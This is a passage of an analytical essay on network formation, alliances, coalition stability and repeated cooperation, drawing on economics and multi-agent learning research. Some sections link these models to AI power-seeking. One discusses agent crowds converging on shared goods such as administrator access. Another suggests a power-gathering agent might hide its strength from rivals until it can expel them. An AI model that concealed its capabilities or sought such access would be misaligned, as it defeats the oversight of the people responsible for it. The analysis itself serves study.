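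*Core and periphery in networks* gives conditions under which the only equilibrium is a star, in which every other agent links to one hub. The hub spends no resources on links and ends up better off than any other agent. An agent doesn't need to be especially capable to become a hub. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), language-model agents chose their own collaborators, and weaker models sometimes ended up in the central positions.

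### Dependence as a cost

In the five-agent star, an outer agent would lose news worth 2.72 if the hub dropped out, while the hub would lose only 0.8 if an outer agent dropped out. The connections model includes no cost for this dependence on the hub, because its links never fail.

A risk of failure can make agents want more ties. Suppose links cost 0.2 to each side, so that the star is stable, but the hub may break down after the agents have incurred these costs. A link between two outer agents is worth an extra 0.16 to each if the hub works and 0.8 if it doesn't. The link is therefore worth its cost if the chance of a breakdown exceeds 6.25%, or 37.5% if links cost 0.4. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's *Structural holes in social networks* (2005), agents similarly add links to get round intermediaries who take a share of every exchange, but the result is still a star, with one agent as the intermediary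 for all the others' exchanges.

An agent can also respond to dependence by working alone. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to weigh what they gain from a partner against what the partner could do to them. They define a partner's power over an agent as the reward the agent would lose if the partner did the worst possible thing for one step and then went back to normal. Turner and colleagues' POWER measures what an agent can achieve, whereas this measures how exposed it is to somebody else. Each agent then maximises

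task reward − λ × the partner's power over it, added up over all steps

where λ sets how much the agent minds being exposed. With several partners, Li and Dennis use their average power.

Suppose an agent can choose between a risky action, which earns 3 if its partner doesn't attack and 0 if it does, and a safe action, which earns 2 either way. The risky action scores 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe one when λ is above 1/3. An ordinary reward maximiser would likewise switch to the safe action when the chance of an attack rises above 1/3. If the risky action earned 6 without an attack and still earned 0 with one, the agent would take it at any λ up to 2/3.

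The penalty has to apply in every situation, including those that arise after something has gone wrong. Li and Dennis imagine workers who avoid an assembly line because any one of them could bring it to a halt. If the penalty applied only at the start, then after one worker failed, the others would stop guarding against failure and form the assembly line, even though they now had reason to trust the group less. Li and Dennis also prove that in any finite game, for any value of λ, there is a set of policies in which every agent strikes its best balance given what the others do.

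They tested two training methods. At each step, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) has probability λ of replacing a partner's action with a harmful one. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) estimates at each step how much harm the partner could do and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward.

The main test is a kitchen based on the game Overcooked. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents share a pot in the middle, and each has a private pot further away. In the time available, they can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other uses a private one, eight if both use private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line at the shared pot. The nine-soup plan exposes the agent using the shared pot, because the other walks past it and could ruin a soup by adding the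 wrong ingredient.

In a second version the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the explosive one. The results, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

| Kitchen | Trained with | Task reward | Partner's power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
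| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosive | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| Explosive | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, PRIM reduced the partner's power by about 60% and the reward by 10%, roughly the difference between making nine soups and making eight. In the explosive kitchen, it removed nearly all the danger with a similar loss of reward. SBPR failed there because a harmful action with a probability of 0.0001 per step occurs only about once in 95 games, too rarely for the agents to learn much from it.

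The PRIM agents became more isolated without hoarding anything. But they lost little by working apart in this kitchen, where the best joint plan yields only one more soup. The agents also shared a single reward, so neither had any motive for sabotage, and Li and Dennis did not test agents with different goals. Their measure covers only one bad step, so it understates the harm a partner could do by turning permanently hostile. PRIM also needs a simulator that can rewind and test the partner's worst move, which agents dealing with real partners wouldn't have.

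### What a crowd can agree on

An online essay, *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, argues that large groups with varied goals will tend to cooperate on exactly the subgoals that a single agent would pursue according to arguments about power-seeking. Agents whose goals differ but don't conflict have reason to work together on any subgoal that helps them all. As more agents join, they can do more together, but fewer subgoals help everyone, and those that remain will be useful for almost any goal.

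The list of subgoals that suit everyone shrinks quickly as a group grows, as some invented numbers illustrate. If a subgoal is useful for half of all possible goals, the chance that ten agents with independent goals all find it useful is about 0.1%. If it is useful for 90% of goals, the chance is 35%. With a hundred agents, even a subgoal useful for 99% of goals suits them all only 37% of the time. A very large group may therefore have no subgoal that suits every member, though a big coalition within it might still share one.

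The essay suggests that crowds would favour slightly different subgoals than a lone agent would. They would want better ways to communicate and organise, and might prefer things they can share freely, such as administrator access to a computer system, to things they must divide, such as money. The connections model supports this, since its agents exchange news, which they keep when they pass it on. The model also shows why a shared interest may not be enough to connect agents. At a link cost of 1.0, all five agents could profit from a star with suitable payments, but they stay apart if they can agree only two at a time.

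The essayist is unsure how much the argument establishes and thinks one version is "trivial and obvious" and another "empirically false", with a useful idea somewhere in between. The argument assumes that goals don't conflict, and it works best if a group can achieve more than its members could separately. One reader replied that agents who dislike where the crowd is heading could band together to stop it, though such a pact looks more fragile.

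Another reader brought up *Highlander*, in which immortals kill one another until the last one wins a prize that gives power over all mankind. The reader argued that ruling alone is useful for many goals too, and that perhaps people cooperate only because each can do so little alone. The connections model partly supports this, since an agent with nothing to learn from others would never form a link. But such an agent would merely keep to itself, whereas the immortals fight because only one of them can have the prize.

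## Can an alliance last when its members could turn on each other?

In the connections model, the farmers' contacts could not attack them. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2015) treats the agents as countries with armies. A link between two countries means that they can fight on the same side, either to defend each other or to conquer another country.

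### A network without wars

Each country has a fixed military strength, and in the simplest version a group is as strong as its members' strengths added together. A group can attack only if one member, the leader, is allied with all the others. The target's allies defend it, except for any that have joined the attack. The attackers win if

strength of attackers > γ × strength of defenders

where γ is the offence-defence balance. If γ is 1.5, defenders with a strength of 2 can hold off attackers with a strength of up to 3. If γ is below 1, attackers can beat a stronger defender. A country is vulnerable if some group could conquer it.

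Jackson and Nei call a network war-stable if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable.
- No two unallied countries could form an alliance that would let them take part in conquering another country.
- No country could drop one of its alliances without becoming vulnerable.

The last condition is there because maintaining an alliance takes resources, so countries won't keep one that doesn't make them safer. As with pairwise stability, countries add or drop one link at a time.

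With only two countries, an alliance has no enemy to guard against, so they drop it. The smallest interesting case has three countries, and everything depends on whether γ is below 2 if they are equally strong:

| Alliances | If γ is below 2 | If γ is 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two countries ally and conquer the third | Stable |
| One pair | The pair conquers the outsider | Each ally is safe alone, so they part |
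| Two or three alliances | Two allies conquer the third country | Every country is safe alone, so they part |

An alliance is therefore either dangerous to some country or useless. Jackson and Nei extend this result by proving that no network with alliances is war-stable, however many countries there are and however unequal their strengths.

To prove this, suppose country A needs its alliance with B because, without B's help, a group led by C could conquer A. B and C can't already be allied, because then C could have invited B to join the attack and A would be vulnerable now. So C can offer B an alliance. If B accepts, A loses its defender and faces the same attackers plus B's army. Together they can conquer A, and B and C share the spoils. A has a reason to drop every ally except those whose defection would destroy it, and somebody always has a reason to offer those allies a better deal.

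Having more allies doesn't protect a country from betrayal. In an example from the paper, five countries form a ring and each is allied with its two neighbours. If countries 3 and 5 also form an alliance, country 3 can lead 2, 4 and 5 against country 1, whose only allies were 2 and 5. If country 1 could survive an attack by all four, it wouldn't have needed allies.

### Peace through isolation

The one exception is the network with no alliances, which is war-stable if the weakest country can hold out alone against the two strongest. For equal countries, this requires γ to be at least 2. If the countries had strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, γ would have to be at least 5, because the two strongest would have a combined strength of 15 against 3. When defence is this strong, isolation is the sensible policy for a country with no interest in trade, because nobody can profit from attacking it and maintaining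 alliances would use up resources without any benefit.

Jackson and Nei apply this to nuclear weapons. If every country had them, defence might be strong enough to keep the peace, but the model then predicts no alliances. In fact there are many alliances and few nuclear powers, so Jackson and Nei conclude that nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation for the relative peace since 1945.

This kind of peace is also weaker than it sounds, because the definition considers only one new alliance at a time. Suppose there are ten equal countries and γ is 2. No pair can conquer anyone, so the network without alliances counts as war-stable. But three countries could conquer a fourth if they formed two alliances at once. Jackson and Nei acknowledge that letting larger groups form alliances simultaneously can only reduce the number of war-stable networks.

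A stronger defence doesn't always make peace easier. Jackson and Nei also consider a rule under which all the attackers must be allied with one another, while defenders need only be allied with the target. If countries are equally strong and γ is between 1 and 2, no network is war-stable. But if γ is below 1 and there are enough countries, some networks with alliances are war-stable. Countries that are easy to conquer have good reason to keep many allies, and if each country belongs to several separate groups, no single group is strong enough to defeat it and its other allies. Past wars give some support for treating the two sides differently. Among wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least three countries on one side, 61% of the possible alliances within attacking groups existed, compared with 33% within defending groups. But attackers were rarely all allied with one another, so Jackson and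 Nei prefer the original rule.

### How trade changes the result

Jackson and Nei then add trade between allies. A country's income from trade rises with its number of partners, but each extra partner adds less than the one before, so there is a best number of partners. A country may now keep an alliance for the income even if the alliance doesn't make it safer. It may also hesitate to conquer a partner, because it would lose the trade.

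Suppose ten partners is the best number for every country, the tenth is worth 3 after costs, and all countries are equally strong. A country that helped conquer one of its partners would lose 3 in trade. If the conquest were worth 6 in total and at least two attackers shared it equally, each would get at most 3, so partners would have no reason to join.

Two of the victim's partners could get around this by starting to trade with each other, which would replace the trade they lost. One of them could also lead its nine other partners into the attack, making eleven attackers against nine defenders (the victim and its eight remaining partners). The attack fails if γ is at least 11/9, or about 1.22. Trade therefore lets equal countries live in peace with ten allies each at a much smaller defensive advantage than they needed without it, when peace required γ to be at least 2 and left every country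 without allies.

A second result holds however rich the spoils are, but only for certain patterns of alliances. If every country has ten partners and no two countries share more than two of them, a γ of 11/7, or about 1.57, is enough for the alliances to last. Attackers share few partners with the victim, so they can't take away many of its defenders. If eleven countries all trade with one another, the victim's ten partners could all attack it at once, so only the value of trade can protect it.

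Trade may protect countries only weakly in this model, because they keep adding partners until the next one isn't worth its cost. If returns diminish smoothly, the last partner is worth barely more than its cost, so losing any one partner does little harm. In the example above, if the tenth partner were worth only 0.1 after costs, a conquest worth more than 0.2 could tempt partners to attack. Trade deters war much better when a partner supplies something that nobody else can.

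### Two centuries of alliances

Jackson and Nei compare the model with historical records, which show a large change around the middle of the twentieth century:

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.525 (1816 to 1950) | 10.523 (1951 to 2003) |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 0.695 (1816 to 1950) | 0.949 (1950 to 2003) |
| Wars per pair of countries per year | .00056 (1820 to 1959) | .00005 (1960 to 2000) |
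| Wars per country per year | .012 (1820 to 1959) | .004 (1960 to 2000) |

The change in the number of alliances looks even larger without the 1940s, when most countries belonged to one of two blocs. From 1816 to 1940, the average was only 1.722. Meanwhile, exports rose from 7.1% of world output in 1950 to 25.3% in 2012.

As countries traded more, they formed more alliances, kept them longer and fought far fewer wars, which fits the model. But the same trends would appear if something else had caused both the peace and the trade, or if peace had made trade possible. Jackson and Nei point out that wealth, technology and the number of democracies changed over the same period.

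The fall in wars per pair of countries also makes the change look larger than it was. The number of countries rose from 75 in 1950 to 192 in 2003, which created thousands of new pairs, many of them too far apart to fight. Wars per country fell by two thirds, while wars per pair fell by more than nine tenths. The rate of all armed disputes per pair, including those that fell short of war, only halved.

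The First World War doesn't fit easily with a simple theory that trade brings peace. Exports were 11.9% of world output in 1913, slightly more than the 11.7% in 1973. Jackson and Nei say there was not yet enough trade in 1914 to prevent war, but their model doesn't specify in advance how much would have been enough.

Jackson and Nei also compare pairs of countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other between 1950 and 2000, and find far fewer wars between those that traded more. Countries that stop trading once they are at war could explain part of this. When Jackson and Nei count only the first year of each war, more trade is still associated with fewer wars, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once they allow for repeated observations of the same pair.

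Other research suggests that countries are less deterred from fighting partners they can replace. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found that two countries were less likely to enter a military dispute if they traded more with each other, but more likely to go to war if one of them traded more with other countries. Jackson gives the example of the Second Congo War, the deadliest war since 1945, which involved eight African countries with relatively few trade ties (Mooney 2014, *Matthew O. Jackson*).

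Trade with both sides can also keep an ally out of a dispute. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* describes how the United States, an ally of both Japan and South Korea, has taken no position on which of them owns a group of islands they both claim. American trade with Japan grew during the dispute. In Jackson and Nei's model, South Korea could count on an ally that hadn't sided with Japan, but an ally with interests in both countries may prefer to do nothing.

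### The fear of being next

In Jackson and Nei's model, countries join any attack they gain from, without considering what their fellow attackers will do afterwards. Suppose three countries have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and γ is 1. Any two can conquer the third, so the model predicts an attack. But if the two weaker countries eliminate the strongest, the stronger of the two can then conquer the other. The weakest country should therefore refuse to join if it thinks one step ahead.

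In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this kind of foresight in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, which considers groups such as juntas and politburos, whose members can expel one another and can't make binding promises not to. In the paper's model, any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can expel everybody else, permanently and without harm to itself. The remaining members share the available resources in proportion to their power, so each wants others expelled but wants to stay. Expulsions continue until no subgroup with enough power wants another.

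A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup with more than half of its power is itself self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself, so we apply it to the smallest groups first. A single agent is self-enforcing, since nobody is left to expel it. A pair with unequal powers isn't, because the stronger member has more than half the power and will expel the weaker. Agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are self-enforcing together. No single agent has more than half of the total power of 12. Any two do, but the weaker of the two won't help expel the third agent, because the stronger would then expel it too.

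If a fourth agent with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22, so expelling anyone takes more than 11. The three weaker agents have 12 between them and can expel the strongest. They can do so safely because no two of them would then expel the third, since the remaining pair could not last. None of them would side with the strongest agent instead, because it would have more than half the power in any group it formed with one or two of them and would then expel its helpers.

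The three survivors' shares rise from about 14%, 18% and 23% to 25%, 33% and 42%, while the strongest agent's share falls from 45% to nothing. This is both an alliance and a monopolisation, and it benefits its members only because it excludes another agent. The trading alliances in the previous model are different, because their members produce income that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Having more power can therefore leave an agent worse off. Suppose the fourth agent had a power of 4.5 instead of 10. Several groups of three would then be self-enforcing and strong enough to take over, and their members would prefer the one with the least total power, because it gives each of them the largest share. The agents with 3, 4 and 4.5 would expel the agent with 5, and the fourth agent would get 39% of the resources. With any power between 1 and 5, the fourth agent would keep a place in the ruling group.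 Between 5 and 12 it would lose everything, and above 12 it would expel all the others.

This complicates the single-agent argument that acquiring resources helps with almost any goal. An agent that gathers power gradually in front of such rivals must pass through a range where they are both able and motivated to remove it. It might do better to stop below 5, or to hide its strength until it exceeds 12. Which is optimal depends on how quickly it can grow and how well the others can measure its power, and the model includes neither.

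Adding a member can also destroy a stable group. Among agents with nearly equal powers, a group of three is self-enforcing but a group of four is not, since three of its members can expel the fourth and then hold together. Three members of a group of five can likewise expel the other two. In a group of six, the three strongest have slightly more than half the power and can expel the rest. The next self-enforcing size is seven, because expelling anyone takes at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last. So two stable groups of three would become unstable if they merged.

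All this depends on the model's assumption that the loser's power disappears. If the agent with 5 instead captured all the arms of the agent with 10, it would have 15 against its partners' combined 7 and would expel them. If the three divided the arms equally, each would still have less than half of the total and the coalition would survive. Members who foresee this should care at least as much about who gets the loser's arms as about how they will share the other spoils.

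The strongest agent might also try to save itself by giving resources away. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, describes an older model by the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook, in which countries can hand over resources to escape an attack. A country survives if it belongs to at least one group that has enough resources to win but would not if any member left. When four countries have resources of 3, 4, 5 and 10, this is true of all of them. The strongest could give 6 to the country with 5, which would then hold exactly half of the 22, so neither it nor the other three together could defeat the other side. The strongest would keep 4 instead of losing everything. Such a gift avoids the commitment problem because it changes who could win a later fight.

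### Allies who expect to fight each other

So far we have assumed that the stronger side always wins. If the outcome of a fight is uncertain, a weaker ally has some chance of beating its partner later, so it may be willing to join a pair that is bound to break up.

In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) studied three players with fixed strengths who fight over a single prize. A contest success function determines each side's chance of winning from the players' strengths. Skaperdas found that two players will ally against the third if and only if this function has a kind of increasing returns, meaning roughly that two forces are more effective together than separately.

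Suppose three agents each have a strength of 1, and a side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. If all three fight separately, each wins a third of the time. If two join forces, their combined strength of 2 counts as 4 against the third agent's 1, so they win 80% of the time. They then fight each other on equal terms, so each has a 40% chance of winning the whole prize. If the chance of winning were proportional to strength, the pair would win two thirds of the time, and each member would have the same one-third chance as when fighting separately. If it were proportional to the square root of strength, allying would reduce each member's chance to about 29%.

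With strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and squares again, the chances are as follows:

| | Agent with 3 | Agent with 4 | Agent with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fight separately | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| 3 and 4 ally | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| 3 and 5 ally | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| 4 and 5 ally | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The agents with 3 and 4 each do best by allying with the other, so the two weaker agents combine against the strongest. Skaperdas finds that this generally tends to happen. The strongest would like to ally with the weakest, but the weakest prefers a partner it has a better chance of beating afterwards.

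The table assumes that a fight is unavoidable. If the agents could instead share the prize in proportion to their strengths, the weakest would get 25%, slightly more than it can expect from its best alliance, so it would refuse to fight. If the three agents were equally strong, two of them would gain by forming an alliance and fighting, because each would expect 40% instead of 33%. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) studies a similar situation, in which three agents start by sharing the spoils of office according to their power. It finds that two may form a coalition even though both foresee that they will turn on each other if they win. Sometimes two agents fight while the third stays out.

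Destructive fighting can easily wipe out the gain from such a coalition. If each of the two fights destroyed 9% of the remaining prize, the 40% chance would be worth about a third of the original prize, no more than each agent had in peace.

Agents may also put less effort into fighting for an alliance than for themselves, a problem that doesn't arise when strengths are fixed. According to Bloch, this happens because allies must share the prize or fight over it, which leaves each with less to gain from victory, and because each would rather let the other do the work. The economist Konrad called this the paradox of alliance formation because it makes it hard to explain why alliances exist.

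A standard contest shows how severe this can be. Three equal agents compete for a prize worth 1, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If they compete separately, each spends 0.22 and gains a net 0.11 on average. If two of them ally but will compete again after winning, victory is worth only 0.25 to each, because they will spend half of the prize's value fighting over it. Together they spend just 0.04 in the first round, while the third agent spends 0.16 and wins 80% of the time. Each ally's net gain falls to 0.03. Even if the allies could commit to an equal split, each would gain 0.11, the same as without an alliance. A peaceful three-way split would give each agent 0.33, because no one would need to spend anything. In line with this, Bloch finds that models of this kind often predict universal peace, and that it is harder to explain why smaller, competing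 alliances form.

One explanation is that allies often contribute different things. Esteban and Sákovics found that no alliance forms when one ally's effort is a perfect substitute for the other's, as in the example above. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, show that alliances can form when the efforts are moderately complementary, meaning that each ally's effort makes the other's more effective. A scout and an archer might therefore find an alliance worthwhile even if two archers wouldn't. If the efforts are too complementary, meaningful alliances again fail to form.

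According to Bloch, an early analysis of real alliances found that only 27% of allies fulfilled their commitments. Many treaties oblige a country to help only in particular circumstances, and later researchers who checked what the treaties required put the figure closer to 75%. Neither figure measures how allies would have behaved in wars that never happened because a potential attacker expected them to help.

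### When power builds up over generations

Agents may also use what they win in one conflict, or the power they inherit, to prepare for the next. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024), a paper for the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting, models several families whose members compete for resources in every generation. Each generation inherits its parents' power, which declines over time, and can invest in more, up to a maximum. Adding power quickly takes disproportionately more investment than adding it slowly. A family with power x wins that generation's resources with probability proportional to e^(λx), where λ sets how much power affects the result.

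Under this rule, an extra unit of power raises a family's chance of winning at the rate

λ × p × (1 − p)

where p is its present chance. This is greatest when p is one half. A family that is almost certain to win has little reason to invest, and so does one that is almost certain to lose. Two evenly matched families therefore drive each other to accumulate power, while one that has fallen far behind gives up and lets its power wear away.

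Papazyan proves that only three kinds of long-run outcome are stable. In an inclusive society, all families have equal power. In an oligarchy, several families have the maximum and the rest have none, and in a dictatorship only one family has any. The outcome depends on how power is distributed at the start. Families that start with similar power tend to end up equal, whereas a family with a large enough early lead becomes a dictator, even though it has no other advantage.

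In a large group, families cannot all stay equal at full power. Suppose λ is 4 and it costs a family 0.5 per extra unit to maintain its power at the maximum. With six equal families, each has a one-in-six chance of winning and gains about 0.56 from an extra unit, so it maintains its power. With seven, the gain is about 0.49, less than the cost, so all of them begin to let their power decline. If λ were 8, as many as fourteen could stay equal. Raising λ, which makes power more effective, can thus protect equality for a time because it gives each family a stronger reason to maintain its power.

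Dictatorships and small oligarchies can survive in groups of any size if the maximum is high enough. With the same numbers, a dictator stops adding power when its chance of winning is about 85%. Each powerless family still has a small chance of winning, so a dictator in a group of a hundred needs about 2.6 times as much power as one in a group of three for the same chance of winning. Papazyan offers this to explain the "Iron Law of Oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that power in large organisations always ends up with a few people.

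The oligarchs in this model monopolise resources together, but they aren't allies. Each one arms against the others, and their rivalry leaves everybody else behind. An outsider might mistake them for a coalition like that of 3, 4 and 5, whose members did help one another. The model also doesn't let the powerless combine, though a hundred families with no chance individually would be the obvious candidates for an alliance against a dictator. Its prediction that power will concentrate applies to competition without coalitions or outside intervention, and coalitions could prevent the concentration or speed it up.

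The result also depends on impatience. In the main model, each generation cares only about its own lifetime. Papazyan notes that the results are similar if the families look ahead but are fairly impatient. If they are extremely patient, with a discount factor close to 1, the only stable outcome is for all of them to hold the maximum power, because catching up requires sacrifice for a limited time and the benefit lasts forever. In that case, the model predicts that the families will be equal but permanently armed against each other.

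## When does repeated contact make cooperation the best policy?

In the models of betrayal so far, an agent that turns on its ally keeps what it wins, and the victim can't respond. If two agents expect to keep meeting, each can base its later behaviour on what the other does now. Patience can then support cooperation, unlike in Harris and simonsdsuo's maze, where the human couldn't retaliate.

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, as in the boundary game.

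### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If δ is the discount factor, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, but at 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67. In the boundary game, where a lone defector gets only 4, the threshold is 1/3.

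When the punishment for defecting is milder, agents must be more patient for cooperation to be the best policy. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, so a defector can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating while its partner punishes it for one round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. If both agents use it and one defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

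| Partner's response to a defection | Defector's payoffs, compared with 3 per round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5, then 1 forever | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5, then 0, then 3 again | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5, then 1, then 3 again | 1 |

A defector facing win-stay, lose-shift gets 6 over two rounds, the same as it would have got by cooperating, so any discounting makes defection worthwhile. Grim trigger deters defection best, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

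The discount factor can also include the chance that the relationship will end. If agents value the next round at 0.9 of this one but have a 50% chance of meeting again, the effective discount factor is 0.45, and grim trigger can't sustain cooperation. Agents that don't discount future rounds need at least a 50% chance of another round after each one, so their relationship must last at least two rounds on average.

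Whether two agents have a reason to cooperate depends partly on whether they know which round will be the last. If they do, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, since nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Because both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that constant defection is the only equilibrium with a fixed end, although people often seem to cooperate in long games of this kind.

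One explanation is that agents are unsure about each other. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds and the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. Ignoring discounting, an agent that cooperates until the partner defects or the last round arrives, and then defects, does better on average than one that always defects if the chance of grim trigger is above 1/19, or about 5%. In a two-round game, the chance would have to be above a third. In a long game, then, even a small chance that the partner is committed to reciprocating can make it worthwhile to cooperate for most of the game.

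### What the folk theorem promises

The folk theorem generalises the grim trigger calculation. An agent's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because an agent that defects gets at least that much. According to the theorem, if agents are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each agent more than its reservation value can occur in a Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game.

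A threat to punish is believable only if the punishers would want to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma they would, because if one agent will always defect, the other does best by defecting too. In other games, punishing may hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that the theorem still holds for two patient players when threats must be believable. After a defection, both players punish each other for a limited time, and a player who fails to do so faces further punishment. With more than two players, the proof requires an extra condition that lets the group reward those who punish.

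Patience makes cooperation possible, but the theorem doesn't determine whether agents will cooperate or on what terms. Constant mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, because neither agent gains by being the only one to cooperate. Exploitation can also be an equilibrium. Suppose agent A defects every second round while B always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. A averages about 4 per round and B about 1.5. B will accept this if the discount factor is at least about 0.84, because departing would reduce its later payoffs to 1 per round.

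### Cooperation among neighbours

In grim trigger, agents remember what their partners did. Cooperation can also spread among agents that remember nothing, if they deal only with their neighbours in a network and successful behaviour spreads locally. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied populations in which each cooperator pays a cost c for every neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. Defectors pay nothing. Repeatedly, one random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with better chances for those that have done well. They found that selection favours cooperation if

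b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, helping must bring each of them more than four times what it costs. "Favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the whole population than a mutation with no effect would be.

Because offspring settle next to their parents, cooperators tend to live beside other cooperators. A cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector. It gains an extra b from that neighbour but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it does better than the defector if b is greater than ck.

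The derivation assumes a fixed network, a population much larger than k, and weak selection, meaning that the game affects reproduction only slightly. The result also depends heavily on the update rule. If individuals instead imitate successful neighbours but sometimes keep their own strategy, b/c must exceed k + 2. If a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, the threshold can fall below the average number of neighbours when better-connected individuals update less often.

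*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact threshold for any network under weak selection. Of 1.3 million random networks, 71% could support cooperation if the benefit was large enough. Strong ties between pairs help most. In a large network where everyone has five equal ties, the threshold is 5, but it falls to about 1.9 if one of each member's ties is ten times as strong as the others. A star can't support cooperation however large the benefit, because its outer members compete with one another and share a single neighbour, the hub, so any help the hub gives a cooperator also goes to the cooperator's rivals. Joining two large stars at their hubs makes cooperation possible, with a threshold of 2.5. A single star was the most efficient network for passing on news in Jackson and Wolinsky's model, but there the payoff from a link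 was automatic and nobody could take help without giving it.

None of this makes cooperation an optimal policy for an individual. An agent whose neighbours don't respond to what it does saves ck by defecting and loses nothing. The rule predicts which behaviour will spread when populations copy successful behaviour, and people don't reliably follow it. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, reports experiments suggesting that network structure alone doesn't solve the problem of cooperation in human groups.

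### Leaving a bad partner

Agents can respond to a defector by leaving. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 ties each, where help was worth twice what the helper gave up. Under the fixed-network rule, cooperation would require help to be worth more than 30 times what the helper gave up. But an agent tied to a defector could try to redirect the tie to one of the defector's other neighbours. When agents adjusted their ties about four times as fast as their strategies, cooperators eliminated the defectors.

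Leaving works only if there is someone better to go to. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed this mathematically for learning agents. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after each series of rounds according to the rewards it received. It doesn't remember what its partner did, so it can't retaliate. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population ends up defecting. If pairs stay together only after both cooperate, then in a series of two rounds cooperation rises when

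b × the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities > 2c.

Suppose b is 12 and c is 1. If half the agents cooperate 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the variance is about 0.2 and cooperation increases. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperation declines, because any new partner is just like the old one. The condition becomes easier to meet in longer series. Keeping pairs together only after both defect has the same effect over two rounds, because cooperating then lets an agent leave a bad match.

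### Do learning agents find these outcomes?

An equilibrium can exist even if no learning process leads to it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when cooperation is stable for agents that use Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. In their model, two agents repeatedly choose whether to give up c so that the other gains b, and each remembers only the previous round.

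Grim trigger is stable when the discount factor is above c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift when it is above c/(b − c). Against win-stay, lose-shift, a defector saves c now but loses b − c in the next round, when both players defect. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25. Win-stay, lose-shift failed with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but it works here because the defector gains only 1 by defecting and then loses 4 in the round of mutual defection.

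In simulations with those benefits and a discount factor of 0.999, agents that started out always defecting switched to win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely experiment. Tit-for-tat isn't stable either, because a patient enough agent playing against it learns to cooperate unconditionally.

Stability means only that agents tend to keep cooperating once they have learned to. Constant defection was also stable in the same simulations, and the agents escaped it through chance variation in their experience. Geng and colleagues tested this directly in a game where both cooperation and defection were stable, and found that agents that learned from smaller samples escaped defection sooner. A learner with more accurate information might therefore defect for longer.

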